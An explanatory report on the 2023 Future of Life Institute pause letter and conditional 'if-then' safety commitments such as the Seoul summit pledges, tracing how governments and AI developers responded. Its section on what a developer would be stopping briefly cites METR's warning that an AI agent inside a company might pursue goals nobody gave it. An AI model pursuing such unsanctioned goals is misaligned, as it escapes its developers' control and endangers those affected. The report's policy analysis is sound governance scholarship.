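# The 2023 AI pause letter and conditional promises to stop: how governments and developers responded

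## Two ways to ask AI developers to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to immediately stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. No laboratory stopped. In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), voluntarily promising the British and South Korean governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below pre-defined thresholds.

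### What a developer would be stopping

Both the pause letter and the Seoul commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A single frontier model can draft a contract, write software and solve mathematics problems, whereas older systems did one job each. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these models. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers. A training run is the computing process that produces a new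 model or a new version of one. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A training run leaves the developer with a file of weights. The developer starts selling access to the model later, sometimes much later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

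A promise not to release a model therefore leaves several risks in place, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can copy the weights, employees can misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about, and an AI agent working inside the company might pursue goals nobody gave it, even during training. METR also pointed out that training is much harder to undo than release. A company can end customers' misuse of a product by withdrawing it, but stopping training after a run is finished still leaves the company with weights worth stealing.

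Companies promise different kinds of stops. In its safety framework (a company's published policy on severe risks), Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no commitment in it to pause development. Under Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, the company does not release a model that reaches "high" risk and stops developing one that reaches "critical" risk.

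Even a call to "stop training" must specify what it covers. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computing power while it answers. A ban on large training runs alone would restrict neither. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional promises, worried in *We're not ready* (2023) that such improvements would accumulate during a ban of this kind, making progress extraordinarily fast once it ended.

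### Stopping now and stopping if

An immediate pause halts some kind of AI development now, regardless of how current models perform in tests. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition is met. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. The threshold is the level of capability or risk that triggers the promise, and the safeguards are called mitigations. The developer has to stop only if its mitigations are not ready in time, so it could keep the promise without ever pausing.

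The table compares the request by the Future of Life Institute with the promise that the UK and Republic of Korea governments obtained.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the stop | Nothing further; the authors held that the time had come | Severe risk that the company's mitigations cannot keep below its threshold |
| When it starts | At once | When the company finds such a risk, which may be never |
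| How long it lasts | At least six months | Until mitigations bring the risk below the threshold |
| Who decides that the trigger has been met | Nobody has to | The company, which sets the threshold with outside advice |
| Who checks | No named body, though the pause should be "public and verifiable" | No named inspector; the company reports publicly and shares some details with its government |

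The pause letter did require one measurement, because it covered only systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power. Engineers can calculate that figure from the plans before the run begins. Dangerous capability is harder to measure in advance because someone has to forecast it or build the model and test it, and the developer's own staff are best placed to do either.

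The letter asked for a pause of at least six months but set no clear test for restarting. It called for laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not say what should happen if the rules were not ready in time. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's conditional policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and would do better to ask companies to adopt that condition. ("RSP" stands for responsible scaling policy, an early name for a safety framework.) Even a permanent stop could take this form, with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

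Hubinger is right that either request can be rewritten as the other, but they place the burden of proof differently. Under an immediate pause, the developer may not train until somebody shows that training is safe, while under a conditional commitment it may train until somebody shows that training is dangerous. The two requests lead to opposite decisions only when test results are unclear. Unclear results are likely, because testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, as Karnofsky concedes in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

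A person can support both requests. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, then called ARC Evals, described what a good conditional policy should contain, including a readiness to pause. It edited the page a month later because some readers worried that the page would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if an immediate pause could be achieved globally and reliably. Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* that he would have the world pause now if the choice were his alone, but he promoted conditional policies because far more people might agree to them.

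### One developer, two requests

Alder, a hypothetical developer, sells a successful model and has booked 60,000 chips for three months, starting next month, to train a larger one.

Suppose Alder agrees to the pause letter. It finds that its planned run would use more computation than the limit allows, so it cancels the start date. It can keep selling its current model and making that model safer or more reliable, since the Future of Life Institute did not ask developers to stop all research or withdraw existing products. Alder can use the booked chips for smaller jobs or leave them idle. It announces the pause and has to let someone confirm it, perhaps by opening its computing records. The Institute wanted all the key developers to stop together and argued that a joint public pause would relieve the pressure on each of them. If Alder stops alone, it takes the loss and still faces that pressure.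 After six months, it has no rule for deciding whether it may begin the run.

Suppose that Alder signs the Seoul commitments instead. The run starts next month, on time. Alder must first write a safety framework, and for a threshold it could borrow the worked example in the primer for the Carnegie Endowment: a model whose coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person would have a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Alder then states what it would need before handling such a model. Determined users must reliably fail to get that help from it, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

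When the model is ready, Alder starts with a quick test, such as an examination in biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, and Alder can release it. A good score proves little, because the model may have memorised similar questions, but Alder must then run slower tests, such as watching novices attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute. A careful developer acts when results come near the threshold rather than waiting for certainty.

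If the model reaches the threshold and both safeguards are in place, Alder sells it. If users can still trick the model into helping them, Alder does not sell it, and under the version METR proposed in 2023, Alder's own staff cannot use it either. If Alder's security is too weak, the Carnegie primer says that it should not even store the model. METR would instead have Alder protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that capability until its security improves.

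So the pause would certainly set Alder back next month, whereas the conditional promise requires some testing and paperwork now and a stop only if several things go wrong. Alder could therefore expect to lose less by making the promise, which does much to explain why that request was easier to accept. But if the condition is ever met, the promise will be hard to keep. Alder will have spent the money and finished the model, and its competitors may be about to release theirs. Alder's own managers will also be the ones interpreting the test results.

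Conditional promises to stop would also allow exceptions or changes. METR suggested that a policy might let a developer continue if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, provided that it told its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The UK and Republic of Korea governments accepted a broader allowance, under which a signatory's approach "may evolve" if the signatory publicly explains the change.

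### Degrees of acceptance

A developer can say yes to a request to stop in several ways, and they differ greatly in what they cost. From weakest to strongest:

1. Acknowledging the request: the developer replies, or grants that the worry is reasonable, and promises nothing.
2. Endorsing it: someone with authority to speak for the company says publicly that the request is right.
3. Signing it: the company puts its name to a text that other people can quote back at it.
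4. Publishing a policy: the company writes down its own thresholds, tests and stop condition (the part that says when it must not train or release a model), so that outsiders can tell what would count as a breach.
5. Bearing a cost under the policy: the company delays a release, holds back a training run or pays for a safeguard that it would otherwise have skipped.
6. Being bound by law: a regulator or a court can penalise the company for going ahead.

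The levels need not be reached in order, since a law can bind a company that never endorsed anything. A company can also be at different levels for different parts of a promise. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities. That is the fifth level for the promise to add mitigations, but it is little evidence of whether the same companies would stop. Who signs also matters, because employees cannot commit their employers. For example, employees signed the statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down, which Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

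The evidence strengthens most between the fourth level and the fifth. Signing a pledge is about as easy for a company that doesn't mean it as for one that does, so both kinds will tend to sign. As a made-up example, suppose that half of all developers would really stop when their condition was met, and that 90 percent of those developers sign a pledge, along with 80 percent of the others. Learning that a company has signed then raises the chance that it is sincere from 50 percent to about 53 percent. Now suppose that 60 percent of the sincere companies, but only 5 percent of the others, would put off a profitable launch because of their policy. Seeing a company do that raises the chance from 50 percent to about 92 percent.

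At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given British testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Signatures still have some value, mainly because they make later backsliding more visible. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Actions that involve a sacrifice can mislead. A company may delay a launch because the product is poor and later credit its safety policy, so observers need some evidence that the policy caused the delay.

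It is also unfair to criticise a company for not stopping if its models have never reached the threshold at which it promised to stop. Companies that received the pause letter could not use this defence, because the letter asked them to stop immediately and anyone could see whether they did.

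## The March 2023 pause letter and how governments answered it

The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter mainly for AI laboratories, but the letter also called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No government imposed one. Some officials said nothing. Most of those who replied pointed to policies they already had, and a smaller group agreed with the concern but left the pause out of their own proposals. The plainest refusals came from US senators, seven weeks after the letter made the news.

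### What the letter asked for

The Institute wanted a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said very few developers could do such training. Outside experts would audit compliance with the safety rules developed during the pause. Meanwhile, researchers would focus on making existing systems more accurate, more reliable and easier to understand.

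The Institute based part of its case on a recent OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and that the most advanced developers might then need to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The Institute replied, "That point is now."

It also argued that societies had halted dangerous technologies before, including human cloning and eugenics. Its most detailed precedent was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists stopped some of these experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for the rest. The Institute proposed the same order for AI, with the stop first and the rules afterwards. But the biologists had stopped voluntarily, so Asilomar offers little guidance on what to do when developers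 refuse.

The Institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not pause quickly, but this call was much vaguer than its request to laboratories. The Institute named no government, law or deadline, and did not say how long governments should wait before stepping in.

Separately from the pause, the Institute wanted developers to help policymakers speed up the governance of AI. It listed seven things that this should include at a minimum:

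- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar marks of origin, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring

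A moratorium would depend heavily on the first two, because to enforce it a government needs an authority that can forbid training runs and a way to find out who is conducting them. The Institute proposed building these during the pause, so a government that followed its advice in March 2023 would probably have had to announce a ban before it could enforce it.

### Who signed it

The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The letter's page is dated 22 March 2023, but the letter became news on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. The total later reached 31,810.

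Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, drew most of the headlines, but the signatures of AI specialists are better evidence of concern inside the field. Bengio and Russell signed, and Fox News reported that researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had too. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed.

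The list also contained false names at first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and some people added others' names without their consent, in some cases maliciously. The Institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top. It also acknowledged that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole letter.

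### The White House and Congress in the first week

The White House did not comment on the letter at first. When Fox News asked for comment on 29 March, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, referred the question to the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy. The Council had still not commented more than 24 hours later.

A reporter raised the letter again at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) on 30 March, asking whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter. The Blueprint gives developers non-binding principles for protecting safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She added that "a comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate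 the federal approach to AI, and that there was nothing to announce.

The same reporter then quoted a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, who had predicted that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too, then said that officials had seen the letter and understood the concerns it raised. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" at least five times during the exchange and neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

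TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that week that Congress was quiet about the letter. Senator Gary Peters had led a hearing on AI earlier in the month but had issued no statement about the letter. Four members discussed AI more generally without taking a position on the pause. Peters told Fox News that he intended to hold a series of hearings. Senator Michael Bennet thought that Congress might eventually create an agency, but that technology companies would have to police themselves in the near term. Representative Ken Buck warned against repeating a decade of inaction on large technology companies, while Senator JD Vance thought it "way too early" to say what Congress should do.

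Some policy analysts thought governments were right to continue with existing plans. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told TechTarget that the letter seemed to assume a need for fundamentally new governance, when the real need was to upgrade laws and regulations already in progress. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected that the letter would shift attention from making AI safe to simply stopping it.

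According to the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI and Digital Policy sought a halt under existing law that same week. It filed a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. The Center's founder, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter. The complaint concerned only releases, so even complete success might not have stopped OpenAI from training a larger model.

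### Britain and others that pointed to existing policy

The British government published its own plans for AI on 29 March, the day the letter made the news. In *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper* (2023), a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, stressed benefits such as better medical care and safer transport. Ministers intended to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount, they wrote that specific regulation of foundation models would be "premature". (Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many purposes.)

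Ministers had prepared the white paper before the letter became news, so it was not a reply, but it made a favourable reply unlikely. They had just decided that it was too early even to write rules for foundation models, so it would have been hard for them to support a ban on training the largest ones.

Paul Scully, a technology minister, told the BBC that he was "not sure" about a pause and that the government's proposals should "dispel any of those concerns", according to *UK goes light-touch on AI* (2023). A parliamentary question then asked for a formal response to the letter. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) replied on 17 April that industry should take part in the debate, praised DeepMind as a responsible innovator and noted doubts about whether some signatures were genuine. The Institute had admitted that some were not, but those doubts did not apply to Bengio and Russell,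 who did support the letter and had advised on its text.

A second question, in the House of Lords, was what plans the government had to work with partners at the United Nations Security Council to pause advanced AI development for six months. In the answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Foreign Office said that the letter was not "expressly targeted" at Britain or any other government, and that Britain would need to adapt its regulation as AI became more powerful. The first statement is true only in the sense that the Institute named no country, since it had asked governments to act if laboratories did not.

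The British security minister said in April that the "genie won't go back in the bottle", as quoted in City A.M.'s *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on artificial intelligence*. This was closer to a refusal than anything Scully had said.

Some members of Parliament wanted more. Ritchie and colleagues report that the Conservative Damian Collins cited the pause letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. He thus shared the letter's view that developers bear the burden of proof, though he did not necessarily support a pause. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government's plans amounted to "toothless exhortation" by existing regulators and would leave AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed.

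Canadian officials also referred to existing plans. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on advanced AI, a briefing for ministers who face questions in Parliament, mentions the pause letter and then turns to AIDA, an AI bill the government had introduced in June 2022, nine months before the letter.

In the letter's first week, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, used it to urge member states to make faster progress on its AI ethics principles, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute presented this as a sign that the letter was creating political will. But UNESCO already had these principles, and the Institute did not report that UNESCO had endorsed the pause. The Institute's account of early reactions includes no response from the Chinese government.

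Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in the same period, but City A.M. gives the reason as privacy, a different concern from the letter's. The Italian order also restricted a product that people were already using, which the proposed pause would not have done.

### Agreement from members of the European Parliament

Twelve members of the European Parliament gave the letter its most favourable official response, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), published on 17 April. All twelve were working on the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on AI, and came from five political groups, including conservatives, liberals, socialists and greens.

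The members shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with its "core message", which they described as the need for significant political attention. This was a generous reading, because although the Institute wanted political attention, its main request was for developers to stop training. The members did not include that request in their own proposals.

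Their proposals were still more specific than the replies from London or the White House. The members promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI. They also wanted non-democratic countries to exercise "restraint and responsibility". They wanted companies to be more open with regulators and keep control of the systems they were building.

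The members conceded that the AI Act, which they had designed around specific high-risk uses such as software that ranks job applicants, needed additional rules for powerful general-purpose systems. This partly answers Meserole's argument that governments only had to upgrade existing efforts, because the members proposed a large upgrade that extended a law about uses to the development of the models themselves.

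Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, was blunter, calling the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" in comments that Fox News reported. The twelve spoke only for themselves, as neither Parliament as a whole nor the Commission, the EU's executive, had signed their statement. But they quickly made progress on their main promise. Ritchie and colleagues record that in June 2023 Parliament added general-purpose AI to its version of the Act, which would require many providers to give information to the businesses that build on their systems.

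### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

US senators first discussed the pause publicly in any detail at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) provides a rush transcript of the exchange, which came near the end of a long session.

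Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the letter as a call for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development and asked whether its signatories were right. Marcus pointed out that the letter covered only systems such as a future GPT-5. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed that moratorium, Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would rather pause deployment until developers had good safety cases, meaning reasoned arguments, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough. He was worried about the release of unreviewed products to perhaps 100 million people, and was not sure that anyone needed to pause the training of GPT-5.

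Altman objected to a pause of fixed length. He told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so a six-month pause would apparently have had little effect on its work on that model. But he thought that audits, tests and safety standards mattered more than "a calendar clock pause", and he did not know what developers would do when the six months ended, or whether they would pause for another six. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to stop because it had found something it did not understand, though it had seen no such reason yet. Altman was describing a conditional stop, but he gave no threshold that would let an outsider tell when OpenAI had reached it.

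Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical and wanted companies to use the time to prioritise ethics and responsible technology. Hawley asked whether a pause would not help them develop those safety protocols. Montgomery repeated her doubt, and Hawley turned to the idea of letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, then argued against a moratorium because of foreign competition. "The world won't wait," he said, adding that adversaries were moving ahead and that "sticking our head in the sand is not the answer". He supported safeguards but not a "flat stop sign". The Future of Life Institute had anticipated this objection, arguing that six months was too short for other countries to catch up and that nobody would win by building a system they might be unable to control. The argument about catching up works for a six-month pause, but the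 letter set six months as a minimum, and each extension would have strengthened Blumenthal's objection.

CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quotes Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, as saying "There will be no pause", because no body existed to enforce one and "nobody's pausing". This was accurate in May 2023, but it is less convincing as an argument against a moratorium, because Booker belonged to one of the few institutions that could have created an enforcement body. At the same hearing, he was among four senators who supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

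Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic, so no witness at the hearing defended the letter's main request. Hendrix records that Marcus said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were and to encourage work on trustworthy AI. If other signatories had similar motives, the number of signatures overstates how many people expected or even wanted a pause.

### The other demands that governments took up

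Governments were more receptive to the Institute's separate list, although it is hard to know how much the letter influenced them. Members of the European Parliament cited the letter directly. Other officials had many reasons to act, including the popularity of ChatGPT and a one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed on 30 May 2023.

At the Senate hearing, the idea of a new regulator attracted far more support than the moratorium. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI tools. Altman agreed and proposed licensing all work above a certain level of capability. He also called for independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release. When asked where the licensing threshold might be, he gave the examples of a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or one that could help create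 new biological agents. Montgomery initially opposed an agency, preferring to build on existing regulators. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles" around any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

Senators and witnesses also discussed liability and how to label synthetic content. Hawley's proposal to let people sue was the strongest version of the letter's demand for liability, though Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Altman favoured requiring clear labels on AI-generated images. These statements at the hearing did not commit Congress to any action.

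The British government went further on public funding. Ritchie and colleagues report that it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, at first largely to build national capability and encourage the use of AI. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit that November, giving Britain a public body with the expertise to test advanced models. It met part of the demand for safety research and outside scrutiny, but it was not the kind of regulator the letter had called for, because the government still declined to regulate the development of frontier models.

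Governments came closest to following the letter in how they tracked powerful systems. Around the time of the summit, Biden issued an executive order requiring US developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers passed in March 2024, singled out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as a possible source of systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceeded that limit when negotiators proposed it. Like the letter's GPT-4 yardstick, both measures separated the few largest training runs from all other AI work. But the Institute had wanted developers to stop those runs, whereas Biden's order let them continue as long as developers reported them to the government.

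## How AI developers answered the pause letter

No company capable of training a model more powerful than GPT-4 agreed to the pause, but few of these companies' leaders dismissed the letter outright. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with parts of it and Sundar Pichai of Google liked its spirit, but neither would promise to stop training.

### What the companies said

OpenAI had the most at stake, because the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 13 April 2023 by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with parts of the letter, according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023), but complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE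 (2023) quoted him. He also corrected an early version of the letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, by saying that it was not and would not do so "for some time". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he also complained that the Institute had overlooked the safety problems of other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

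At the Senate hearing in May, Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and defended OpenAI's record. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it, and had seen nothing worrying enough to stop it from training the next model. On 30 May he signed the one-sentence warning about extinction, which did not call for a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised.

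Pichai discussed the letter on the *Hard Fork* podcast on 31 March. When the hosts asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to pause, he asked what that would mean if other companies carried on. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). He supported regulation and thought the Institute had probably meant to start a conversation.

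Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, objected more strongly. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, records that he refused to sign, as did Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a passage quoted in *WilliamKiely's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis says that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help" and might even have made things worse.

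Microsoft declined to comment to Fortune. Its co-founder Bill Gates, who no longer ran the company, told Reuters on 3 April that he did not understand who could stop or "why to stop", and questioned whether every country would agree (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). He preferred to "identify the tricky areas" of a technology with huge benefits.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the most hostile reply in a conversation with the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. He compared the proposal to "a new wave of obscurantism" and wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public, not research and development. Aidan Gomez, who ran the smaller developer Cohere, told the Financial Times in June that the pause was "not plausibly implementable".

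Anthropic gave the most guarded answer, neither objecting to a pause nor promising one. On the day the letter made the news, a company spokesperson told Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, and pointed to an earlier company blog post.

Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, signed the letter. His company was best known for helping to create Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and the letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Stability AI therefore probably had to change very little to comply.

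### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk signed the letter while setting up an AI company of his own. The dates, all in 2023, are as follows:

- 9 March: the date on the Nevada filing for X.AI, which names Musk as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*
- 22 March: the date on the pause letter, which became news a week later
- 14 April: the filing came to light, as AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) reports
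- 16 June: Musk told a conference in France, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause"
- 12 July: he announced xAI publicly, in a post that *Elon Musk’s xAI Generative AI Company Publicly Debuts* (2023) reproduces
- 14 July: he described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023)

Musk registered xAI almost two weeks before the date on the letter. This did not breach the letter's terms, since the Institute had not asked anyone to refrain from founding a company and xAI still had no products in July. But a pause by the leading laboratories would have helped a newcomer, so his signature is weak evidence that he was willing to make a sacrifice. Musk said that he wanted his view on the record, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. At the July launch he said that he would pause advanced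 AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, according to Tesmanian, a news site that follows his companies.

### Training during the six months

OpenAI apparently did not train GPT-5 between late March and late September 2023. Altman's statements in April and May suggested this, and in June he said that the model was still not close. For its next flagship model, OpenAI thus did roughly what the Institute wanted, but for its own reasons and without promising anything. Accepting the pause would have required little immediate change, so OpenAI's decision to decline suggests that Altman objected to the kind of commitment, which could have been extended and which outsiders would have had to verify.

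The Decoder noted that Google was developing Gemini, its next large model, over the same period. Google released the first versions that December, so some of the training very probably fell within the six months. Neither Google nor OpenAI published how much computation its model had used, so outsiders could not tell whether Gemini had exceeded the Institute's threshold. They also could not verify Altman's statement about GPT-5, which conflicted with a Morgan Stanley analysis from February.

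When the six months ended, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained that AI companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might occur (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023).

### Enforcement without governments

Developers most often objected, as Pichai did, that a company pausing alone would lose ground and could not check that its competitors had stopped. Ng agreed that only governments could enforce a pause, but thought a government ban would be "terrible innovation policy". Hassabis asked who would have monitored compliance.

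The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause, and hoped that a joint public commitment would free them to take one. Hassabis later said that there were only a few leading developers and that they all knew each other. This unintentionally gave the institute's idea some support, because a voluntary agreement is easier to reach among four or five companies than among forty.

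Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, explained in an interview how enforcement might work (Albergotti, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, 2023). He said that few companies make the specialised chips, and that the largest computing centres use megawatts of power and are visible from space. Governments could require chip makers to know who their big customers are, he added.

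This is a reasonable plan for finding the computers, but it is less useful for learning what they are doing, because satellites cannot show whether a training run is forbidden or permitted. Tegmark also expected developers to build equally capable models with far less hardware, which would make illicit training harder to find.

Pichai was right that a reliable pause needed governments, and no government could have built an inspection system in the time available. But the Institute had already asked governments to act if companies did not. Anyone who accepts Pichai's premise and thinks a pause is desirable should ask for a government moratorium. Pichai instead asked in general terms for regulation, and for more time to think.

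### Rivals and China

Bill Gates told ABC in May that pausing only "the good guys" would probably hurt whoever paused (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so he could warn about AI, also declined to sign. He thought that people in China would carry on if Americans stopped, and that a ban would be very hard to verify because developers can build AI in secret more easily than states can build nuclear weapons.

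The state of Chinese AI at the time supports the Institute's reply that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Bove reports that the search company Baidu had disappointed investors with its chatbot in March, and censorship laws limited the data some Chinese firms could train on.

Tegmark went further, calling the China problem "overhyped" and saying that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He pointed out that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than the United States had on its own, and argued that the Communist Party would never let a company build something able to overthrow it. The crackdown is good evidence that Beijing can restrain its developers, but much weaker evidence that it would do so because Washington had. Tegmark named no Chinese official who had offered to match American restraint.

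Hassabis had a different worry about rivals. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. By its end, a talented programmer in a parent's garage would have the computing power of a data centre, and "random actors" would have replaced the handful of developers who knew each other. This is a serious argument against a long ban on training that leaves hardware alone, but it barely applies to a six-month pause, in which chips improve only modestly.

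### Missing technical detail

Altman's complaint that the letter lacked technical nuance was fair for the version the Institute first published. Kahn noticed on the first day that it did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Pringle could not tell whether the pause would cover Tesla's work on robots and self-driving chips.

The Institute then suggested a limit based on computation but still gave no number. The obvious choice was the amount of computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4. OpenAI kept that figure secret, so Altman was better placed than anyone to supply the detail he found missing. He could also have proposed a better place for the pause, but in April he apparently did not.

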